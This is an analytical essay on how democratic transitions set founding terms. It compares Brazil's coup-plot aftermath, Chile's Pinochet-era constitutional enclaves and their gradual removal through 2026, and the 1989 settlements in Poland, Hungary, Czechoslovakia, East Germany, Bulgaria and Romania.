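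In September 2025 a panel of five justices sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting to stay in power. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Brazil* (2026) notes that the plan included killing Lula. The panel also convicted seven of his allies, including three army generals and a former navy commander. Brazil had never before convicted officers of that rank for attempting a coup. The evidence about civilian control of the military is mixed. Senior officers joined the plot, but the commanders of the army and air force testified that they had refused to.

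Some lawyers see the plot as a consequence of the 1979 amnesty. I-CONnect's *The Federal Supreme Court's Last Chance to Align Brazil* argues that repeated impunity encourages new attacks on democracy. This is plausible but hard to test. Spain also kept its amnesty and has had no comparable attempt since the early 1980s, while Argentina put its junta on trial and then faced barracks revolts.

Bolsonaro's allies in Congress wanted an amnesty for the convicted. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Amnesty and conventionality control* argues that an amnesty would breach Brazil's human rights obligations. Congress settled on a compromise that changes how judges calculate sentences for two of the crimes. It also lets prisoners move earlier to a lighter regime, as Martins explains in *Lei da Dosimetria* (2026). The compromise became law in May 2026 over Lula's veto.

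Lula defeated Bolsonaro's son Flávio in the 2026 presidential election. The Straits Times reported in *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) that on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court, including Moraes and Dino, voted to uphold the law shortening prison sentences. Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest, and Moraes is expected to decide how much shorter it will be. According to Prado (2026), in *STF começa hoje a julgar dosimetria e definir alcance da redução*, the leader of Bolsonaro's party in Congress had already said that the party was no longer interested in shorter sentences, and was again demanding a full amnesty.

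## Chile since 1988

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in the coup of September 1973. Unlike Brazil's generals, he committed himself to a timetable, which required a plebiscite that he lost in October 1988. He handed over the presidency in March 1990, but his constitution stayed in force, he remained head of the army for another eight years, and his civilian supporters had enough votes in the Senate to block most reforms. Chileans have since amended the constitution many times and voted by more than three to one to replace it, but then rejected both proposed replacements.

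### The timetable and the plebiscite of 1988

*La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile* (Valenzuela 1997) traces the constitution to Pinochet's wish to be a proper president, ranking above the other commanders in the military junta. Chilean presidents serve fixed terms, so becoming one meant accepting an end date. An advisory council proposed a five-year transition followed by free elections. Pinochet apparently wanted sixteen years in office, and his advisers persuaded him that this would look bad unless voters renewed his mandate halfway through.

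The transitional articles of Chile's 1980 constitution made Pinochet president for eight years from March 1981. Before that term ended, the commanders of the armed forces and police, including Pinochet, would choose a candidate for the next eight years, and voters would say yes or no. If they said no, open elections would follow within about a year. The risk of losing seemed small, because Pinochet had won plebiscites in 1978 and 1980 with no electoral register, no opposition broadcasts on television and no effective monitoring of the count.

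After a slump in which output fell by about 15 per cent, a long series of protests began in May 1983 but did not dislodge Pinochet. From late 1986 part of the opposition, led by the Christian Democrat Patricio Aylwin, began to consider beating him in the plebiscite set by his constitution, which it had always called illegitimate. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled that the plebiscite had to follow the electoral laws written for the future democracy. The regime's own National Security Council had appointed the judge who did most to bring about this decision. The ruling meant a new electoral register, free television time for the opposition, party observers at every polling table and an independent tribunal for the final count. The United States ambassador and the Catholic bishops also pressed for a fair vote, and about 90 per cent of adults registered.

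On the evening of 5 October 1988 the government's first partial results showed Pinochet ahead. When the count turned against him, the government stopped publishing figures, and some officials looked for a way to produce a total in his favour. At about nine o'clock the opposition released its own returns from the polling tables. After midnight the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told a reporter outside the presidential palace that the No had won. Inside, the other commanders reportedly refused to sign a document giving Pinochet full powers over the armed forces. Valenzuela takes this scene from a newspaper reconstruction and warns that it may not be entirely reliable, but believes that the transition nearly failed that night.

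The No won by 54.7 per cent to 43 per cent of all ballots. IPS, which leaves out blank and spoiled ballots, reports 55.9 to 44 per cent and a turnout of 97.5 per cent of registered voters. Thousands of volunteers had made a false count hard to sustain, which street protest could not have done. But the volunteers could not have stopped the army from cancelling the result, so the opposition depended on the other commanders to prevent that. Those commanders probably saw that annulling the vote would discredit the constitution they wanted to preserve.

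### The reforms of 1989

The winners did not demand Pinochet's resignation or a provisional government. Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989* explains that they considered both unrealistic because the armed forces had lost a vote but had not been defeated militarily. *Chile 1989* reports that an attempt to hold reform talks in December 1988 failed when the interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, refused to meet an opposition delegate whose party included Communists.

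The right soon had its own reasons to negotiate. It expected an opponent to win the presidency in 1989 and, under the constitution, to serve for eight years. Shortening the term required another plebiscite, which the right could hardly win alone. The right had also noticed a loophole in the rules for amending the constitution. Amendments needed three-fifths or two-thirds of each chamber, but once Congress had approved one, the president could rewrite it by veto, and a simple majority could pass the new version. A few votes from the right for a modest reform could have let the new government change almost anything.

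National Renewal, the more moderate party of the right, began talks with the opposition alliance, the Concertación, in April 1989. When Pinochet rejected terms that Cáceres had accepted, Cáceres resigned and several ministers threatened to follow. The other commanders insisted on a deal, and Pinochet took Cáceres back. On 30 July voters approved 54 constitutional changes, with 91 per cent of valid votes in favour, according to MDWiki's *1989 Chilean constitutional referendum*.

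The opposition's main gains were:

- The ban on parties that spread "totalitarian" doctrines or class struggle ended, so the Communists could be legal again.
- The number of elected senators rose from 26 to 38, while the number of appointed ones stayed at nine.
- A new civilian member ended the military majority on the National Security Council.
- Congress could make important amendments at once, without waiting for the next Congress to approve them too.

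In return, the Concertación gave up the veto loophole and accepted that the outgoing government alone would write the law on the armed forces. It also gave the right an argument it had lacked since 1980, that Chileans had approved the constitution in a free vote.

Scholars disagree about how strong the opposition's position was. *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (Heiss and Navia 2007) argues that the opposition could accept or reject the government's proposals but not modify them, and that the military gave up restrictions on parties in exchange for more autonomy. Valenzuela argues that the opposition had more leverage because the regime needed the opposition's voters. Some on the Concertación's left wanted to keep the loophole and use it after taking office. That was the stronger move on paper, but it would have worked only if the army tolerated it, and Aylwin thought the resulting instability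 could invite another coup.

In its last months, Pinochet's government passed what Chileans call *leyes de amarre*, "tie-down laws". These gave tenure to nearly all civil servants, leaving the new president about 400 posts to fill, whereas Pinochet had controlled some 30,000. They also barred Congress from investigating the old regime. Generous retirement payments to Supreme Court justices opened nine seats, a majority, for Pinochet to fill.

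### How the authoritarian enclaves worked

*Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (Valenzuela 1990) uses Chile to illustrate two ways in which unelected people can limit an elected government. Tutelary powers allow them to supervise the government as a whole, within vague limits. Reserved domains remove particular policies from elected officials' control. Ordinary democracies also insulate some policies, for instance by making a central bank independent, but their politicians agree to do so. A reserved domain depends on an open or veiled threat to bring back authoritarian rule. Valenzuela dislikes the usual term "authoritarian enclaves", because an enclave is separate from its surroundings and these rules were central to Chilean politics.

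The constitution created a tutelary power by making the armed forces guarantors of the "institutional order", but did not specify how they should guarantee it. They could do so through the National Security Council, where the heads of the army, navy, air force and police held four of the eight votes. The council could give the president, Congress or the Constitutional Tribunal its opinion on anything it considered a grave threat to the institutions. In practice it caused little trouble. Aylwin, who won the presidency in December 1989, convened it several times to discuss matters such as drug trafficking and crime.

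Pinochet's command of the army mattered more. The transitional articles let him keep it until March 1998, and he refused when Aylwin asked him to resign. He confined troops to barracks in December 1990, and soldiers in combat dress gathered at army headquarters in Santiago in May 1993, both times while the authorities were investigating army payments to his son. Presidents also could not freely choose later commanders, who had to come from the five most senior officers. These commanders served for four years, and the president could not dismiss them without the Council's consent.

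The military budget was a reserved domain. It could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. The armed forces also received 10 per cent of the export sales, not the profits, of the state copper company, Codelco, and could spend this money on weapons regardless of what Congress thought they needed.

Other rules distorted representation. Of the nine appointed senators, the National Security Council chose four, the Supreme Court three and the president two, and in 1989 all of them came from institutions that Pinochet had shaped. Voters chose the rest of Congress in districts with two seats each. Every list could run two candidates, and the leading list won both seats only if it received more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Otherwise each list won one. In a district with 100,000 valid votes and two lists, the result could look like this:

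| | Concertación | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Weaker candidate | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| List total | 66,000 | 34,000 |
| Seats | 1 | 1 |

The Concertación needed more than 68,000 votes to take both seats. The right therefore won one of the two seats with 34 per cent of the vote, and its stronger candidate entered Congress with fewer votes than the Concertación candidate who lost. This happened in Santiago in 1989, when Jaime Guzmán, one of the constitution's main authors, won a Senate seat with about 224,000 votes, while the Socialist Ricardo Lagos lost with about 400,000.

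With about a third of the vote, the right won 48 of 120 deputies and 16 of 38 elected senators. It fell short of half the seats nationally because in some districts the Concertación won twice the right's vote and took both seats. The Concertación led 22 to 16 among elected senators, but the appointed senators put it behind, 22 to 25.

Supermajority rules protected all of this. "Organic constitutional laws" governed the electoral system, the armed forces, the central bank and several other subjects, and Congress could change them only with four-sevenths of each chamber. In a Senate of 47 that meant 27 votes, five more than the Concertación had. Most constitutional amendments needed 29 or 32. For example, Pinochet's government published an organic law on education the day before he left office. Replacing it got onto the agenda only after huge student protests in 2006, and even then the government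 had to negotiate the new law, passed in 2009, with the right.

### How the enclaves ended

| Enclave | How it ended | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's army command | His eight extra years ran out | March 1998 |
| Tutelary role of the National Security Council | Reforms made it an advisory body that only the president can convene | 2005 |
| Commanders whom the president could not dismiss | Reforms let the president dismiss them after informing Congress | 2005 |
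| Appointed and lifetime senators | Reforms abolished the seats | 2005, in effect from March 2006 |
| Two-seat districts | A new electoral law introduced proportional representation | 2015, first used in 2017 |
| Copper revenue | Congress replaced it with a multi-year budget | 2019 |
| Two-thirds and three-fifths votes for amendments | Congress lowered both to four-sevenths | August 2022 |
| Four-sevenths votes for organic laws | Congress lowered them to an absolute majority of members | January 2023 |

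Reform took so long because it required the consent of those who benefited from the old rules. In the mid-1990s the leaders of National Renewal agreed to abolish the appointed senators, but the rest of the right in Congress voted the proposal down. Fear of a coup explains less of the delay after about 1998, when Pinochet left the army and British police arrested him in London.

By 2005 the appointed senators were no longer useful to the right. Their terms lasted eight years, and from 1998 elected Concertación presidents filled some of the seats. Former presidents who had served six years also became senators for life. Pinochet took such a seat in 1998 and the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei took one in 2000. Lagos, by now president, would have been next. The right also wanted to win presidential elections and had reason to distance itself from Pinochet, especially after US investigators found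 his secret bank accounts in 2004. Congress passed the 2005 reforms by an overwhelming majority. Lagos, who had lost to Guzmán under the two-seat system, signed the amended constitution, and his signature replaced Pinochet's.

The two-seat districts lasted another decade because they still helped the right and suited many Concertación incumbents, who could usually expect to win one of the two seats. Congress replaced them after Michelle Bachelet's centre-left coalition won large majorities in 2013 and secured the remaining votes it needed from independents and a small group that had left the right. The new law gave each district between three and eight deputies and allocated seats in proportion to votes.

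Chile thus partly supports Karl's idea of "frozen" democracy. The founding terms lasted between eight and thirty-three years, long enough to shape pensions, schools and health care for a generation, but elected politicians eventually removed all of them by legal means. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo treat Chile as one of many countries where outgoing rulers wrote such protections.

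### The protests of 2019 and two rejected constitutions

In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares set off riots in Santiago, and the centre-right president, Sebastián Piñera, declared a state of emergency. A week later more than a million people marched in the capital. Most complained about low pensions, costly health care and inequality, and many came to blame the constitution, which gave private providers a strong position in social services.

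Before dawn on 15 November 2019, leaders of most parties in Congress signed an agreement to hold a referendum on a new constitution. Crowds had forced them to make this pact. The Communists did not sign, and Gabriel Boric, then a left-wing deputy, signed only in his own name. The opposition won a "blank page", which meant that the 1980 constitution would not apply by default where the drafters disagreed. The right expected to hold at least a third of the seats in the drafting body, so it sought and won a rule that every article would need a two-thirds vote there.

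| Vote | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2020: write a new constitution? | 78.3% in favour | 51% |
| 4 September 2022: approve the first draft? | 61.9% against | 86% |
| 17 December 2023: approve the second draft? | 55.8% against | 84% |

The right's guarantee failed almost at once. In May 2021 the right won only 37 of the 155 seats in the Constitutional Convention, well short of a third, while independents, many of them from the protest movements, did very well. The convention's draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state, abolished the Senate and listed many social rights. After voters rejected it, the parties kept tighter control of the second attempt by agreeing on twelve principles in advance and having experts prepare a text. But in May 2023 the right won enough seats on the elected council to rewrite that text alone. Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency, reported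 that the council voted on more than a thousand amendments, many of which limited labour and individual rights or gave private health care constitutional rank. When voters rejected this draft too, José Antonio Kast, whose Republican Party had dominated the council, said there was "nothing to celebrate", according to the Taipei Times (2023).

I-CONnect's *From upheaval to uncertainty* points out that the left and then the right each forced through a constitutional draft without the minority's agreement. This fits Sánchez-Cuenca's explanation that Spain reached consensus because the 1977 election was a near tie. In Chile, one side won each assembly easily, had little reason to compromise, and then lost the referendum.

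The protests secured a vote on replacing the constitution, which three decades of parliamentary bargaining had not done. They could not determine what would replace it, partly because the people voting kept changing. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, and the number of voters rose from about 7.6 million to 13 million. At least two in five of those who voted on the first draft had therefore not voted on whether to write one, and turnout in the election of the convention had been lower still. Other plausible reasons for the draft's rejection include the unpopularity of President Boric, who backed it, scandals in the convention, false claims during the campaign, and real opposition to plurinationalism. But many activists had taken the 78 per cent vote for a new constitution as support for their programme, when it showed only that voters wanted a different constitution.

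The process did leave one lasting change, a lower threshold for constitutional amendments. In 2022 some centrist senators were urging people to reject the draft and reform the existing constitution afterwards. Voters had little reason to believe that reform would follow while the right could still block amendments, so the senators proposed lowering the threshold to four-sevenths. Congress did so in August, three weeks before the referendum.

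### The constitution in 2026

The 1980 constitution, heavily amended, is still in force, and nobody is formally drafting a replacement. Kast won the presidency in December 2025 and took office the following March. In August 2026 he proposed constitutional amendments against organized crime. Latorre's *Kast presenta en La Moneda su reforma constitucional sobre seguridad* (2026) observes that the proposal reopened a subject the right had preferred to avoid since 2023. El Mostrador's *Kast retira reforma de seguridad y deja caer estado de excepción* (2026) reports that one clause would have let the president maintain emergency rule for up to 240 days without prior approval from Congress. Human Rights Watch's *Chile* (2026) urged Congress to reject the amendments as a threat to a broad range of rights.

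*Kast rechaza retirar reforma constitucional y pone urgencia de 30 días* (El Mostrador, 2026) reported that Kast lacked the 29 votes, out of 50 senators, that he needed to amend the constitution. I-CONnect had warned that the lower threshold might let whichever bloc reached it amend the constitution repeatedly without the other side's consent. So far, the threshold has been high enough to prevent this. The old rules would have required 30 votes for most chapters and 34 for the one on rights, so the 2022 change made the most difference to amendments affecting basic freedoms.

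Kast abandoned the emergency clause at the end of September after some of his own allies objected to it. Cooperativa's *Gobierno baja su reforma de seguridad y senadores presentarán nueva propuesta* (2026) reported on 6 October that the government had dropped the whole reform. ConstitutionNet's *Chile’s liberal democracy at a crossroads* attributes the withdrawal to widespread criticism. Two days later, five senators from government and opposition parties introduced their own amendment, which would still widen the president's power to declare a state of emergency when a threat is imminent. Senado de Chile's *Presentan reforma constitucional para combatir crimen organizado y fortalecer estado de excepción* (2026) records that it went to the Senate's constitution committee, whose centre-left chairman, Pedro Araya, is one of the amendment's sponsors.

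## Eastern Europe in 1989 and the settlements that followed

Chile's opposition had seventeen months between winning the plebiscite and taking office. In Eastern Europe the time available ranged from years in Poland to days in Czechoslovakia and Romania, so the region offers a rough test of whether speed affects the quality of founding terms. The older advice, which Di Palma summarizes from the political theorist Robert Dahl, was that most countries should avoid rapid democratization even in a power vacuum, because institutions take time to build and people take time to get used to them. But a quick collapse has the advantage of leaving the old rulers little time to extract guarantees.

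The table measures each crisis from its open beginning to the point where the rulers agreed to competitive elections or lost power.

| Country | Length of crisis | Who negotiated | Mobilization | First free election | Full constitution | How the terms have fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Nearly 9 years (August 1980–April 1989) | Communist leaders and Solidarity | Nearly 10 million union members in 1981, smaller strikes in 1988 | October 1991 (June 1989 partly free) | April 1997 | Text almost unchanged, conflict over courts since 2015 |
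| Hungary | 16 months (May 1988–September 1989) | Communist reformers and the Opposition Roundtable | Over 100,000 at a reburial in June 1989 | March–April 1990 | April 2011 | One party replaced them in 2011, another rewrite began in 2026 |
| East Germany | 3 months (September–December 1989) | Communists, their allied parties and citizens' movements | 70,000 in Leipzig, several hundred thousand in Berlin | March 1990 | West Germany's, from October 1990 | The state dissolved within a year |
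| Czechoslovakia | 12 days (November 1989) | Communist government and Civic Forum | Several hundred thousand in Prague, general strike | June 1990 | Slovak September 1992, Czech December 1992 | Federation split in 1993, both later constitutions in force |
| Bulgaria | Under 5 months (November 1989–March 1990) | Communists and the Union of Democratic Forces | Tens of thousands in Sofia | June 1990 | July 1991 | In force, amended several times |
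| Romania | 1 week (December 1989) | Nobody until the regime fell, then the National Salvation Front and new parties | Mass uprising, over 1,000 dead | May 1990 | December 1991 | In force, revised in 2003 |

The countries with slow transitions were the last to write proper constitutions. Poland took until 1997 and Hungary until 2011, while Bulgaria and Romania, where former Communists won the first election, had new constitutions by the end of 1991. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if haste had led to makeshift terms.

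Speed also depended on timing, so part of its apparent effect was an effect of going later. Poland's negotiators went first and did not know what the Soviet Union would tolerate. By November, the Czechs and Slovaks had seen a non-Communist prime minister take office in Warsaw while Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

### Poland's round table

The Polish strikes of 1988 were much smaller than those of 1980, but the government could no longer repair the economy without the workers' consent. In August the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, met Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the banned union Solidarity, and proposed talks. According to Munck and Leff, the party wanted backing for its economic programme and did not intend to introduce the democracy that Solidarity sought. It also objected to two of Solidarity's advisers, Adam Michnik and Jacek Kuroń, whom Wałęsa refused to drop. The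 Central Committee agreed to legalize the union only after the party leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, and three colleagues threatened to resign in January 1989.

The talks ran from 6 February to 5 April. Three main groups dealt with politics, the economy and trade unions, and about a dozen smaller ones covered subjects such as the courts, the media and mining. When a group got stuck, Kiszczak, Wałęsa and a few others met privately at an Interior Ministry villa in Magdalenka, outside Warsaw, with Catholic clergy present. Solidarity became legal again and could compete for about a third of the lower house and every seat in a new Senate. The Communists got a presidency, meant for Jaruzelski, with strong but poorly defined powers. The economic group agreed that wages would rise by 80 per cent of inflation, but the first Solidarity-led government replaced this with tight wage limits in January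 1990.

Solidarity's negotiating team consisted mostly of moderates close to Wałęsa. Groups that rejected any deal with the Communists, such as Fighting Solidarity, stayed out of the talks. Grażyna Staniszewska was the only woman on the union's side of the main table, although women had run much of its underground press.

These exclusions did less damage than Venezuela's because the pact collapsed so quickly. The Communists lost the June election badly, and by September Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki was leading a government. But the private meetings at Magdalenka became a lasting grievance, and part of the Polish right claimed that Solidarity's leaders had agreed there to protect the Communists. Lech Kaczyński, who attended some of the meetings, later co-founded Law and Justice (PiS), the party that gained most from resentment of the post-1989 order.

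### Hungary's talks and the referendum of November 1989

Hungary's Communists faced no mass union, and they hoped to deal with the opposition groups one at a time. In March 1989 those groups formed the Opposition Roundtable to keep the party from playing them off against one another. The party wanted its satellite organizations, including the official unions, to join the talks. The party and the opposition compromised on a three-sided table, with the satellites as a "Third Side".

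An agreement of 10 June set the rules for the talks. In the text published by the Wilson Center, the participants promised to take no unilateral steps that would defeat the purpose of the talks, and to pass no laws before reaching political agreement. The second promise was important because the Communists still controlled parliament. Each delegation also had to win its own organization's acceptance of the result and then defend it in public.

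The University of Maryland describes two committees in Hungary's negotiations, one political and one social and economic, with six working groups each. ENRS's *Regime Change in Hungary* counts 1,302 representatives and experts, and reports that Imre Pozsgay, the party's best-known reformer, accepted free elections at the second full session on 21 June. Hungary's negotiators therefore settled the principle of free elections almost at the start, less than three weeks after the Polish Communists' defeat, whereas Poland's had spent weeks bargaining over how free an election could be.

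The public had little part in these talks. In *Building Democracy*, Bozóki distinguishes an early stage of Hungary's transition, when independent movements revived, from a later one in which old and new elites negotiated. The largest crowd came on 16 June for the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister the Communists had executed after the 1956 uprising. Viktor Orbán, then a 26-year-old leader of the youth party Fidesz, gave a speech there calling for free elections and the withdrawal of Soviet troops.

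On 18 September the negotiators agreed on a package that included constitutional amendments, a constitutional court and an electoral law, but they disagreed about the presidency. The Communists wanted voters to choose a president before the parliamentary election, expecting Pozsgay to win. József Antall, leader of the centre-right Hungarian Democratic Forum, proposed a compromise: the president would be largely ceremonial and parliament would normally elect him, but voters would choose the first one (Budapest Business Journal, *The ‘Four Yeses’ Referendum and the Election of Árpád Göncz*). The Alliance of Free Democrats and Fidesz, both liberal parties at the time, refused to sign because of the popular vote for the first president (Budapest Business Journal, *30 Years of Freedom*).

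The two parties did not try to block the rest of the package. They collected about 200,000 signatures for a referendum, well above the 100,000 that obliged parliament to hold one under a law passed that June. The ballot combined the disputed question, whether to elect the president only after the parliamentary election, with three easier ones about removing party cells from workplaces, making the ruling party account for its property and disbanding its militia. The Democratic Forum asked its supporters to stay at home. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Hungary's Vote Battle*, the government added a confusing "explanation" to the ballot.

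Nearly 60 per cent of Hungary's 7.8 million voters took part on 26 November. IFES's *The Movement Toward Democratization in Hungary* calls this the Eastern Bloc's first free national vote in decades. Yes won on the presidency question by about 6,000 votes out of 4.3 million, while the other three questions passed easily. The Los Angeles Times' *Opposition Boosted by Hungarian Vote* (1989) called the result a blow to Pozsgay's hopes. The presidential election planned for January did not take place.

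A tiny majority had therefore removed the main advantage the Communists had negotiated for themselves. In Brazil, far larger crowds had failed to win a direct election because Congress could ignore them. Hungary's dissenters succeeded with fewer people because they could legally put one clause of the pact to the voters. At the election the following spring, 96 per cent of the winning candidates were new to parliament, according to Hi-story Lessons' *The First Free Elections Are Held*.

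### Collapse in Czechoslovakia and East Germany

In Czechoslovakia's brief, one-sided talks, the opposition raised its demands each time the government tried to evade them. It temporarily kept the Communist constitution to reach an election quickly.

That choice later caused serious problems. The constitution, last overhauled in 1968, gave Czechs and Slovaks separate blocs in one chamber of the federal parliament. Amendments needed three-fifths of each bloc, so 31 of the 300 federal deputies could stop any amendment if they came from the same bloc. The rule hardly mattered while the Communist Party told deputies how to vote, but after 1990 it gave each side a real veto. In July 1992 Slovak deputies used a similar rule to block Václav Havel's re-election as president. The federation ended six months later without a referendum.

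Munck and Leff see this as the typical danger of a rapid rupture. The opposition postpones constitutional questions while it is united, then has to settle them after it has split into rival parties. The rules inherited in 1989 made agreement harder, but Czechs and Slovaks had disagreed about the federation for decades, and the winners of the 1992 elections in the two republics also wanted different economic policies. More time in 1989 might have produced a better amendment rule, though probably not a shared view of the state.

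East Germany's round table met from December 1989 to March 1990 and commissioned a draft constitution. The new parliament declined to consider it because voters had just backed parties that wanted quick unification with West Germany. The founding terms then came largely from West Germany, so the case is little evidence of whether haste produces bad terms.

### Former Communists in charge: Bulgaria and Romania

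On 10 November 1989, after consulting Moscow, younger Bulgarian leaders removed Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled for 35 years. They then opened political competition before a stronger opposition could form. Round-table talks began in January 1990, when the opposition Union of Democratic Forces was only weeks old. The renamed Communists won the June election and had a majority in the assembly that wrote the constitution. Munck and Leff call the constitution largely democratic, though some of its wording could restrict free speech and minority organizations. Dozens of opposition deputies refused to sign it.

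In Romania the National Salvation Front, led by the former Communist official Ion Iliescu, took power on the day Ceaușescu fled. It first said it would only prepare elections, then decided to run in them. After protests, it gave new parties half the seats in a provisional council but kept control of the government and state television. It won about two-thirds of the vote in May 1990. When protesters continued to occupy a square in Bucharest, Iliescu appealed for help, and miners came to the capital and beat demonstrators and opposition supporters.

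The Bulgarian and Romanian constitutions have nevertheless lasted, and elections removed the former Communists from office in Bulgaria in 1991 and Romania in 1996. A constitution can therefore survive a very unequal beginning, though partly because those who first benefited from it had little reason to replace it. Bulgaria's parties have also struggled to form governments under their constitution, and the country held seven parliamentary elections between 2021 and 2024.

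### Poland's constitution of 1997

The round table left Poland with a lower house that few people considered entitled to write a constitution. It also left a presidency that Wałęsa won by popular vote in December 1990, which gave him a mandate he could use against any draft he disliked. The 1991 election put 29 parties in the lower house, and no government lasted long enough to complete a constitution. In 1992 parliament passed a "small constitution", which covered only relations between president, government and parliament.

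The parties descended from the Communist regime won the 1993 election, and new thresholds kept several right-wing parties out of parliament. About a third of voters had backed parties that won no seats. To make up for this, parliament let any group of 500,000 citizens submit a draft constitution, and the Solidarity union submitted one with about a million signatures. The final text was a compromise among the post-Communists, the Peasant Party and the liberals. Mazowiecki's preamble addressed both those who believe in God and those who do not. In May 1997 about 53 per cent of voters approved the constitution on a turnout of 43 per cent.

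The constitution's text has hardly changed since, because amendments need two-thirds of the lower house. PiS never came close to that when it governed from 2015 to 2023. Without amending the constitution, it used ordinary laws and disputed appointments to gain control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which enforces the constitution, and the body that nominates judges.

Donald Tusk's coalition replaced PiS in December 2023 but has been unable to undo most of these changes. Karol Nawrocki, who won the presidency in 2025 with PiS's support, can veto the coalition's bills, and in 2026 Tusk still lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him. The veto dates from the presidency created for Jaruzelski, although the 1997 constitution made it easier to override.

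### How two-thirds became a weapon in Hungary

Hungary's amended constitution of October 1989 was provisional by its own terms. It required a two-thirds majority for many important laws, so that no government could change the basic rules alone. After the 1990 election, Antall agreed with the Free Democrats to shorten the list of such laws, and parliament elected a Free Democrat, Árpád Göncz, president. Laws on courts, media, elections and local government still needed two-thirds, as did constitutional amendments, which required neither a referendum nor a second vote after an election.

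Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve constitutional changes protects minorities only if no single group wins that many seats, and Hungary's electoral law gave the largest parties a substantial bonus. In 1994 the Socialists and Free Democrats together won 72 per cent of the seats. They could have written a constitution alone, but in 1995 they chose to require four-fifths of parliament to approve the rules for drafting one. Their attempt to write a new constitution failed the following year.

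In 2010 Orbán's Fidesz, by then a right-wing party, won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. It repealed the four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote, which was possible because the requirement did not cover its own repeal. In April 2011 parliament passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and Greens boycotted the process, and there was no referendum. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with its own choices. It also required a two-thirds vote to change parts of family, tax and pension policy, so a later government with an ordinary majority could not have changed them. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reports that Fidesz governed with a two-thirds majority for a total of 14 years.

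On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz on a turnout of 79 per cent. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that the result closely resembles the previous one. Fidesz won 67.8 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 70 per cent with the same vote share in 2026. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using the same supermajority tools as Orbán.

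He has used them quickly. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains that a June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which bars Orbán from returning. Népszava's *Alaptörvény-módosítás* (2026) reports that a further amendment, which took effect on 19 July, provided for the end of President Tamás Sulyok's mandate, retired constitutional judges over 70 and limited how long deputies can serve. Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés* (2026) reports that Amnesty International criticized Tisza for rushing to elect a new constitutional judge with its two-thirds majority, though the government also proposed letting the court choose its own president. Removing Orbán's appointees may be necessary for elections to have any effect on policy, but it also sets a precedent that each new two-thirds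 majority may replace the last one's judges.

Magyar says that neither the provisional constitution of the transition nor the 2011 law became the constitution of the whole nation, according to Ancsy (2026), in *Magyar Péter*. In December 2026 the government published a bill on how to draft a new one. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, describes a 40-member body:

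- Tisza's parliamentary group would nominate 10 members and the opposition groups 6.
- Parties outside parliament would nominate 4.
- Civil organizations concerned with the rule of law would nominate 7.
- Law faculties, a legal research institute and the Academy of Sciences would nominate 10.
- The bar, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor would nominate 1 each.

Citizens can comment on the bill until 15 January 2027, and Magyar expects the process to take about a year. The body's membership is much broader than in 2011, but its role would be only advisory. Gábor (2026), in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, cites the political scientist Gábor Török, who sees self-restraint in the plan but notes that the government would write the final text. Unlike either side in 1989, Tisza can be sure of getting its way alone, so the other members will have influence only if it chooses to listen.

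The planned referendum may give the opposition more leverage. Magyar Nemzet's *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026) warns that the vote could be invalid under present rules, which require more than half of the electorate to cast valid ballots. Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote on a 79 per cent turnout, or about 43 per cent of the electorate. A Fidesz boycott could therefore defeat a constitution that only Tisza's voters wanted.

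Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system to stop any one party from winning a constitutional majority, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). If Tisza follows through, the new system may protect future political minorities more than any wording in the new constitution.

### Speed against its rivals

Munck and Leff argue that the mode of transition affects how evenly matched the competing elites are, which rules they adopt and whether the losers accept those rules. They expected consolidation to be easiest in Hungary, where two fairly balanced sides had to discuss the constitution before they competed for votes. They considered Bulgaria's mode of transition the least promising and expected Poland's clashes between president and parliament to continue. Their article appeared in April 1997, the month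 Poland's parliament passed its constitution.

Hungary did well for two decades and then became the region's clearest case of one-party control. Munck and Leff had noticed that its electoral law encouraged the first government to act high-handedly, but they considered the law mainly an advantage because it produced coherent government.

Jon Elster, Claus Offe and Ulrich Preuss pay more attention to the conditions under which people write rules. In *Institutional Design in Post-communist Societies* (1998), they compare the task to rebuilding a ship at sea. Politicians had to create a state, a market economy and a constitution at once, while competing for office under whatever rules existed. Elster had argued separately that countries usually write constitutions in a crisis, when calm deliberation is hardest. His argument fits the Czechoslovak veto and Hungary's provisional text well. It also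 helps explain why slow negotiations did not produce better constitutions, since negotiators with more time still did not know which rules would later help them. The 1998 book gives more weight to inherited attitudes and social patterns than to how each regime fell.

Michael McFaul and Valerie Bunce reject the advice to balance power between the old regime and the democratic opposition. In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2002), McFaul argues that after communism the stronger side usually imposed its preferred regime. Democracy was most likely where democrats were stronger, while an even balance more often led to conflict or partial democracy. In *Rethinking Recent Democratization* (2003), Bunce adds that mass protest helped democracy by showing that the old order had lost its support and giving new leaders a mandate to break with it.

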